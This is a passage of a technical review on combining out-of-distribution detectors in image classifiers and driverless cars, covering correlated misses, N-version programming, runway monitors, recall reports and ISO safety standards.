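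Adding any second detector might have produced some of these gains, so Shin and Kim replaced PLUS with each of six existing detectors at the same weight. Across the seven networks, adding an existing detector raised near-OOD AUROC by an average of 3.4 points, about three fifths of the 5.5-point average gain with PLUS. That fraction ranged from 39% on the ResNet-50 to 94% on a Wide ResNet.

These averages include detectors that had nearly failed, which almost any partner would improve. The six partners also include ASH, which lowers the average for existing partners on networks where it fails. A stricter comparison pits PLUS against only one strong partner, a Mahalanobis score computed on feature vectors of equal length. PLUS was the better partner for all 17 other detectors on the ResNet-50, but for only 9 of 17 on MaxViT, another transformer.

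However, PLUS does contribute something that the existing detectors don't. When Shin and Kim added it to combinations of two existing detectors, near-OOD AUROC rose in all 714 cases. The average gain was between 1.7 and 5.1 points, depending on the network.

### When a weak score helps and when it hurts

Combining detectors can improve detection, whether they use different scores on the same features or the same score on different features. Walkowiak and colleagues' experiments allow the two approaches to be compared, because their 15 detectors come from computing three scores on each of five summaries of a network's activations. On one ResNet, the best single detector with the standard summary separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 95.8%. Merging the three scores raised this only to 96.3%, while merging the five Mahalanobis scores raised it to 98.9%.

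On CIFAR-100 images, however, which resemble CIFAR-10 much more closely, the five Mahalanobis scores together reached 85.7%, less than the 87.2% of maximum softmax probability alone. Combining different scores worked better, with three reaching 88.3% and all 15 detectors reaching 89.3%.

A detector can also use a second kind of input. Doorenbos, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition*, work with systems that classify actions from video frames and from optical flow, a map of the motion between frames. On familiar clips, a simple linear formula predicts the joint classifier's output almost perfectly from the separate video and flow outputs. The formula is less accurate on unfamiliar clips, so the detector uses its error as one of three scores. With a large set of everyday actions as the familiar data, the detector averaged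 89.1% on four far-OOD sets, against 86.0% for the best earlier method, though an earlier method did slightly better on two of the four.

*Beyond Raw Similarity* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2026) instead combines two versions of CLIP, a network that compares images with text. One version is adapted to the familiar classes, and the other stays frozen. The score adds four similarities between the two versions' image and text vectors, so an unfamiliar object that matches a familiar class in the adapted version must also match it in the frozen one to be accepted as familiar. If the two versions' image vectors are an angle $\delta$ apart, the total cannot exceed $4\cos(\delta/2)$. An angle of 60 degrees lowers the maximum only from 4 to 3.46, so the bound alone doesn't ensure that the detector flags the object.

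Engineers can measure some of this diversity without outliers. The variance of the average of three standardised scores on familiar images is

$$\tfrac13+\tfrac29(\rho_{12}+\rho_{13}+\rho_{23})$$

where each $\rho$ is the correlation between two of the scores. It falls from 1 for three copies to one third for uncorrelated scores, and a smaller variance allows a lower threshold at the same false-alarm rate. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard choose two of their settings by minimising this quantity.

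Low correlation between two detectors' scores isn't enough to make them worth combining, because pure noise is uncorrelated with everything. When Shin and Kim replaced their 16 chosen directions with random ones, adding the resulting signal to a strong Mahalanobis score lowered near-OOD AUROC by 0.2 to 0.4 points on three networks. A useful second detector also has to respond to unfamiliar objects, and familiar images can't fully show whether it does.

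How much a score helps also depends on what kind of unfamiliar input appears. In *TriScore*, adding the flip-and-crop measure to an equal-weight combination worsened detection of attacked images but raised average AUROC on ordinary new classes from 81.9% to 82.9%. It is unclear how weak the measure itself is on attacked images, because one of the study's tables gives its AUROC as 61.2% and another as 55.4%.

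Gursoy and Mansard reduce the damage by varying the weights. Their rule gives a standardised score more weight the further it exceeds a high percentile of the scores for familiar images. Suppose the energy score is 3 standard deviations above its average and the other two scores are average. An equal-weight mean would be 1.0. If familiar scores follow a bell curve, the rule gives energy about 90% of the weight, for a total of about 2.7. When no score is unusual, the rule reduces to the plain average. It therefore keeps some of the sensitivity of "any" while still averaging moderate evidence.

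The trio of GEN, nearest neighbours and softmax, whose average was higher than *TriScore*'s, beat it on only two of the four networks, and other combinations of existing detectors had lower averages. These are AUROC figures averaged over ten attacks:

| Combination | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT | Swin-T | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TriScore* | 62.1% | 72.1% | 63.1% | 65.9% | 65.8% |
| GEN, nearest neighbours and softmax | 61.1% | 71.7% | 64.5% | 69.7% | 66.8% |
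| GEN, GradNorm and softmax | 59.1% | 66.5% | 63.4% | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| GEN, ViM and GradNorm | 57.5% | 65.6% | 61.5% | 65.9% | 62.6% |
| Logistic model trained with labelled outliers | 59.2% | 71.6% | 60.2% | 62.6% | 63.4% |

GEN alone averaged 63.3% on these attacks. Adding nearest neighbours (57.8% alone) and softmax (59.9%) raised that by 3.5 points, even though both are weaker than GEN, so it evidently matters a great deal that detectors make different errors. Replacing nearest neighbours with GradNorm, which averaged 50% on the attacks, no better than guessing, removed the whole gain. The combination with ViM did worse than GEN alone. Yet GradNorm was in the best group of four in *Combine and Conquer*, where the unfamiliar images showed new classes.

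The successful trio beat *TriScore* only when Gursoy and Mansard merged its detectors by rank. It scored lower with equal weights or their own weighting rule. The trio also requires a lot of computing time and storage. In a timing test on CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours took 380 seconds and *TriScore* took 65. For ImageNet, the stored features would take up between 3.9 and 15.5 gigabytes, depending on the network.

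If new classes are the only concern, a steady single detector may be enough. GEN's AUROC on them stayed between 83.3% and 92.8% across the four networks, while *TriScore*'s fell as low as 80.0%. Adding PLUS to GEN improved near-OOD detection by 2.6 to 4.3 points on the three main networks Shin and Kim tested. Computing the extra signal takes at most 0.2% of the time of a typical classifier run.

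## The safety argument for several detectors, and the problem of shared failures

The argument for giving a safety-critical system several OOD detectors has four premises:

1. Nobody can list in advance all the unfamiliar objects that the system will meet.
2. Every detector misses some types of object.
3. Different detectors miss different types.
4. A missed object can lead to harm.

If all four hold, a second detector will sometimes catch a dangerous object that the first one missed. How often depends on how much their misses overlap, which average miss rates do not measure.

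### How well the premises hold

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) supports the premise that a complete list is impossible. Traditional safety assurance requires engineers to have most of the relevant knowledge before a system goes into service, but they cannot have it for an open environment.

Engineers can shorten the list by defining an operational design domain, the set of conditions the system is built for. In an example from Hodge and colleagues, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign is inside it, even if the training images hardly ever show that sign. The car can still meet unexpected hazards, such as a ladder falling off a lorry, whatever domain the engineers choose.

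The experiments on image classifiers strongly suggest that every detector misses something. Detectors share more of their failures on some objects than on others. In the NINCO tests, a second detector could have helped a lot with cupcakes but little with fur seals.

Whether the premise about harm holds depends on the rest of the system. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, point out that unfamiliar inputs are not always dangerous and familiar ones are not always safe. A car that overlooks a paper cup comes to no harm, and a car with lidar may brake for an obstacle it cannot identify. The argument also needs a fifth premise, that a warning lets the system act more safely than it would have without one.

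### Chains, gates and a flooded lane

Driverless cars sometimes hit the same kind of object repeatedly. In May 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles after collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025), covers 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone.

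Waymo attributes the collisions to how its software detected the object or how it responded. The record therefore suggests a perception failure, but it does not distinguish failures to see a chain from failures to react to one. It also cannot show how well OOD detectors work, because the filing does not mention whether the cars had any.

Chains across a road are foreseeable. Waymo had identified them as a weakness before the regulator opened its investigation, and it says its software updates made such collisions much less likely. When engineers have anticipated an object, a direct fix like this is probably better than relying on a general detector of unfamiliar things.

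Two later recalls show why a warning alone is not enough. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reports that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane. Another detector would not have helped, since the car had already detected the water. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reports that its cars might drive into freeway construction zones at speed, possibly because the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards or because it failed to recognise the zone. An OOD detector could help only with the failure to recognise the zone.

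### When both detectors miss

Suppose that two detectors each miss a share $p$ of unfamiliar objects, and that an alarm from either one is enough. Count a miss as 1 and a catch as 0, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two detectors' misses. A correlation is a covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, which here equals $p(1-p)$. The covariance is the chance that both miss minus $p^2$, so

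$$P(\text{both miss})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two detectors each miss 10% of the objects, 1% of the objects are missed by both when the misses are independent, and 10% when the misses coincide. If the correlation between misses is 0.3, both detectors miss the same 3.7% of objects, nearly four times as many as under independence.

The same correlation matters even more for better detectors:

| Each detector misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, at a correlation of 0.3 | Ratio |
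|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3.7% | 3.7 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.31% | 31 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | about 300 |

Misses can be correlated even if the detectors have nothing in common. Suppose that 10% of objects are hard, and that each of two detectors misses 55% of the hard objects and 5% of the rest, or 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, the detectors miss the same 30% of the hard objects and the same 0.25% of the easy ones. Both therefore miss 3.25% of all objects, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.25.

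Opposite blind spots make shared misses rarer. Suppose that animals and debris are equally common, that detector A misses 19% of animals and 1% of debris, and that detector B misses 1% of animals and 19% of debris. Each again misses 10% overall. If the misses are independent within each type, both detectors miss the same object only 0.19% of the time, about a fifth of the 1% expected if their misses were independent overall. Detectors with opposite weaknesses can therefore do better than independent ones, and an engineer should look for them.

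These calculations leave both thresholds unchanged. Tightening them to hold down false alarms would increase the misses.

### Why scores from one network fail together

Two scores computed from the same feature vector are both limited by the information in that vector. The more similar the vectors for a fur seal and a sea lion are, the harder it is for any score computed from them to tell the two animals apart.

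Hodge and colleagues divide OOD detectors into "filters", which are part of the main model, and "wrappers", which are separate algorithms placed around it. A filter is efficient because only one algorithm has to run, but its performance is closely tied to the model's. A wrapper can assess inputs independently, but it often suits only one model.

A separate network should help more than another formula because it may have learned features that the main network lacks. But two networks that learn the same 1,000 classes from the same photographs may both mistake doughnuts for bagels. A network trained on broader data, or for a different task, is more likely to tell them apart.

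Combining different sensors should help because they measure different physical properties. Lidar measures distance, so an object whose colour blends into the road in a camera image can still stand out by its shape. But some conditions are hard for both cameras and lidar. A small, distant object fills few pixels and returns few laser points, and heavy fog can degrade both signals. One system improved modestly after adding cameras to a lidar detector, but less than half of that improvement came from the images.

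### Twenty-seven programs and one million tests

Software engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming, in which several people or teams write programs to the same specification and the programs vote on the output. Its advocates expected independently written programs to fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 programs written by students at two American universities. Each program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile.

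Knight and Leveson ran the programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst was correct on 99.03% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

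Some of these failures came from a shared misconception. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Other programmers, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, tested for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of them among the 231.

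Other joint failures came from faults that seemed unrelated. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* explains that the programs were computing related functions for those inputs, even where the faulty code had nothing in common. Similarly, several detectors can miss the same hard object for different reasons.

Redundancy still helped. On average, a single program failed on 0.07% of inputs and a vote among three failed on 0.004%, about 18 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 0.0001%. A NASA group later ran a similar test on 20 other programs and also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent, though voting reduced the failure rate there from 0.6% to 0.02%.

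The expectation that failures would be independent came from hardware. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that spare parts are very effective because physical parts can wear out independently, but that design faults are not necessarily independent. A detector's blind spot is more like a design fault than wear, because it is there from the first day and affects every car with the same software.

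The analogy suggests that OOD detectors will share failures too. Scores computed on one network may share more of them than the students' programs did, because the scores depend on the same weights, while the students wrote their code separately. But engineers can deliberately choose detectors that work in different ways. Knight and Leveson suggest something similar for software, pointing out that hardware designers look for common failure modes and change their designs to remove them, rather than leaving diversity to chance.

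### Merged detectors of AI-generated images

Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, report mixed results from merging detectors of AI-generated images. Three detectors produced five scores, which a set of decision trees combined into one probability. On 2,000 real and AI-generated faces, the merged system had an AUROC of 98.96%, compared with 99.61% for the best single score.

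After Singh and colleagues retrained the trees on part of the same collection, the merged system reached 99.85%, compared with 99.60% for the best single score calibrated on the same images. On 80 screenshots, neither the original merged system nor any of its scores was clearly better than guessing. The real and AI-generated faces also had different compression settings, so the high figures may partly reflect differences in compression.

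Scores with shared parts behaved alike. Three of the five scores came from one architecture trained in different ways. Two of these disagreed on 14% of the faces, the lowest rate for any pair, compared with an average of 34%. Unusual image shapes also made all three fail at the same time, because they shared a preprocessing step.

The merged system handled such breakdowns badly. When Singh and colleagues gave it a single-pixel image, four of the five scores were missing. The remaining score put the chance that the image was AI-generated at 2%, but the merged output was 99.85%. The training data apparently contained no missing scores, so the trees' output was arbitrary. A simple rule requiring working scores from at least two architectures would have stopped the system from giving an answer.

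Only part of this carries over to OOD detection. A detector of AI-generated images learns from examples of what it has to catch, so engineers can retrain the merger when they have labelled images from the new setting. They have no such labels for unfamiliar objects on a road. The AUROC figures are therefore weak evidence about detecting road debris. The breakdown is more relevant, since a car's camera or one of its detectors can also stop working. A combination rule needs testing under those conditions too.

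### Three monitors on a runway approach

Monitors that use different information should share fewer failures. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested this on an object detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They used three monitors:

- an operating-domain monitor, which checks the aircraft's position and angles against fixed limits
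- an OOD monitor, which compares an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with those of the training images
- a model-scope monitor, which compares values from the object detector's last layer with values from its correct detections

Dario and colleagues apply the term OOD only to monitors that use the input alone. Under their definition, most of the usual OOD detectors, including energy and Mahalanobis distance, are model-scope monitors because they depend on the model's features or outputs.

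The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training set. All percentages in the table are shares of these images.

| Monitors | Undetected errors | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating domain | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| OOD | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model scope | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% |

If the three monitors had missed errors independently, 10.0% of the images would have had undetected errors, so the actual overlap was very small. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors are complementary.

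However, three monitors that rejected images at random would also be independent. Together, the real monitors rejected 40.8% of all images. Rejecting that many at random would leave undetected errors in about 12.0% of the images, not much worse than the 10.5% left by the real monitors. The OOD monitor rejected 20% of the wrong results and 19% of the correct ones, so it hardly detected errors. The model-scope monitor did better, rejecting 20% of the wrong results and 8% of the correct ones. Low correlation alone is therefore not enough. The operating-domain monitor is also meant to enforce limits on use, which this comparison does not measure.

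Dario and colleagues then added noise, blur, fog and brightness changes to the images. With the strongest noise, the object detector was wrong on 81.6% of them. The OOD monitor caught all of these errors, but only because it rejected every image. The model-scope monitor caught fewer than 6% of the errors. Dario and colleagues explain that disturbances which affect the model also affect a monitor that relies on the model's internal values. We can expect this kind of shared failure from scores on one network, although these tests used corrupted images rather than unfamiliar objects.

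### Monitors in safety cases and standards

Manufacturers usually present evidence of a system's safety in a safety case, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to Hodge and colleagues, OOD detection can contribute at several stages, from checking the training data to monitoring the system in operation. They want engineers to give a detector a measurable target, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of just asking for it to be robust.

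Engineers also have to plan what happens after a warning. Hodge and colleagues mention human intervention, a safe fallback, and later updates to the data or the model. Operating records can show that an assumption in the safety case no longer holds.

For road vehicles, the main guidance comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends two older standards to AI. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken component. ISO 21448 applies to vehicles that rely on sensors and algorithms to understand their surroundings, and covers risks from functions that are inadequate even when nothing is broken. It would cover, for example, a car that overlooks a ladder because no training image contained one.

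ISO considers it impossible to set detailed requirements for every use of AI in vehicles, because the uses vary widely and the technology changes quickly. Under ISO/PAS 8800, each project instead needs its own safety argument. The topics in the document include technical safeguards during operation, data collection in the field and repeated evaluation of the argument. It also contains patterns for redundant designs, adapted from a more general ISO report. A manufacturer that relies on two detectors therefore has to make its own case for that design, and it would be reasonable to ask for their joint miss rate as evidence. ISO has already marked the document for revision.

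### Costs, limits and alternatives

A car on a motorway cannot simply stop whenever a detector raises an alarm, because stopping in fast traffic may be more dangerous than driving on. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that could respond more easily when two programs disagreed. A Swedish railway system turned the signals red. The flap control system of the Airbus A310 disconnected, and the crew could continue with backup procedures.

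A graded response avoids some of this difficulty. Ferreira and colleagues argue that stopping for every object a car senses would be too conservative. They give the example of an emergency braking system that stops for a pedestrian but only slows slightly for a moving vehicle. A car could likewise slow down when one OOD detector flags an input, and brake hard when lidar confirms an obstacle in its lane. Having several detectors gives the car more information for choosing a response. However, the milder response can be inadequate, as the flooded-lane recall showed.

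False alarms add up quickly. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 5% per image, a common setting in research, would mean 1,800 false alarms in that time, and even 0.01% would mean three or four. Engineers can try to reduce false alarms by requiring a warning to persist over several images, but consecutive images are so similar that they often cause the same false alarm.

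Combining detectors can increase false alarms. The merged system of Singh and colleagues wrongly flagged 6.6% of real faces, compared with 0.7% for the best single score. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 13% of the merged system's alarms would be correct, compared with 57% of the single score's.

Computing time is also limited. In the same system, the slowest detector took 4.2 seconds per image, while the other two together took 0.05 seconds. Two of the slowest detector's three scores used about two thirds of the total time, and removing both made no measurable difference to the AUROC on faces. For OOD detectors, the scores that take the least extra computation come from the main network's own features, but these scores are also the most likely to share its failures. One small separate model may be a better use of limited computing time than ten more formulas for the same features.

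Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, cite a maximum of $10^{-8}$ failures per driving hour for road vehicles. Showing with 95% confidence that a car meets this limit would take about 300 million hours of driving without a failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that statistical testing cannot establish such low rates for software. Experiments also cannot justify the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently at that level, so multiplying two measured miss rates cannot establish such a low rate either.

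Goldman and Tsotsos add that image test sets are not random samples of what a camera will see. Curators usually choose the classes and then collect images for each one. A confidence interval calculated from such a set does not apply to the real world, however many images the set contains. The problem is worse for unfamiliar objects, because nobody has a complete population of them to sample from.

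Even so, tests can expose a false assumption of independence. Suppose two detectors each have a miss rate of 10%. If their misses were independent, they would both miss 1% of objects. But if both miss the same 37 of 1,000 test objects, the joint miss rate for objects like those is 3.7%, with a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, which rules out 1%. Engineers should therefore count joint misses directly and break them down by type of object.

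A low joint miss rate would be only one part of a car's safety. Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets a dangerous unfamiliar object once every 1,000 hours, and that one undetected object in ten causes a crash. With a joint miss rate of 3.7%, the car would have $3.7\times10^{-6}$ such crashes per hour, 370 times the limit of $10^{-8}$. Even with independent misses, the rate would be 100 times too high. Other protection, such as braking for any solid obstacle regardless of its class, would have to bring the rate down to the limit.

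A single good detector may also beat several weak ones. A detector that misses 3% of objects is better than a pair that together misses 3.7%, and it avoids the false alarms a second detector would add. In the experiment by Knight and Leveson, six programs never failed, and any one of them would have been better than a vote among three average programs.

It is hard to identify the best one in time. All 27 programs had passed an acceptance test of 200 cases, and it took a million more cases to identify the six that never failed. Choosing between OOD detectors is harder, because their ranking changes with the network and the kind of object. An engineer can start with the detector that performs best in tests on the actual network, and add another only if it catches objects the first one misses and the combined false-alarm rate is acceptable.
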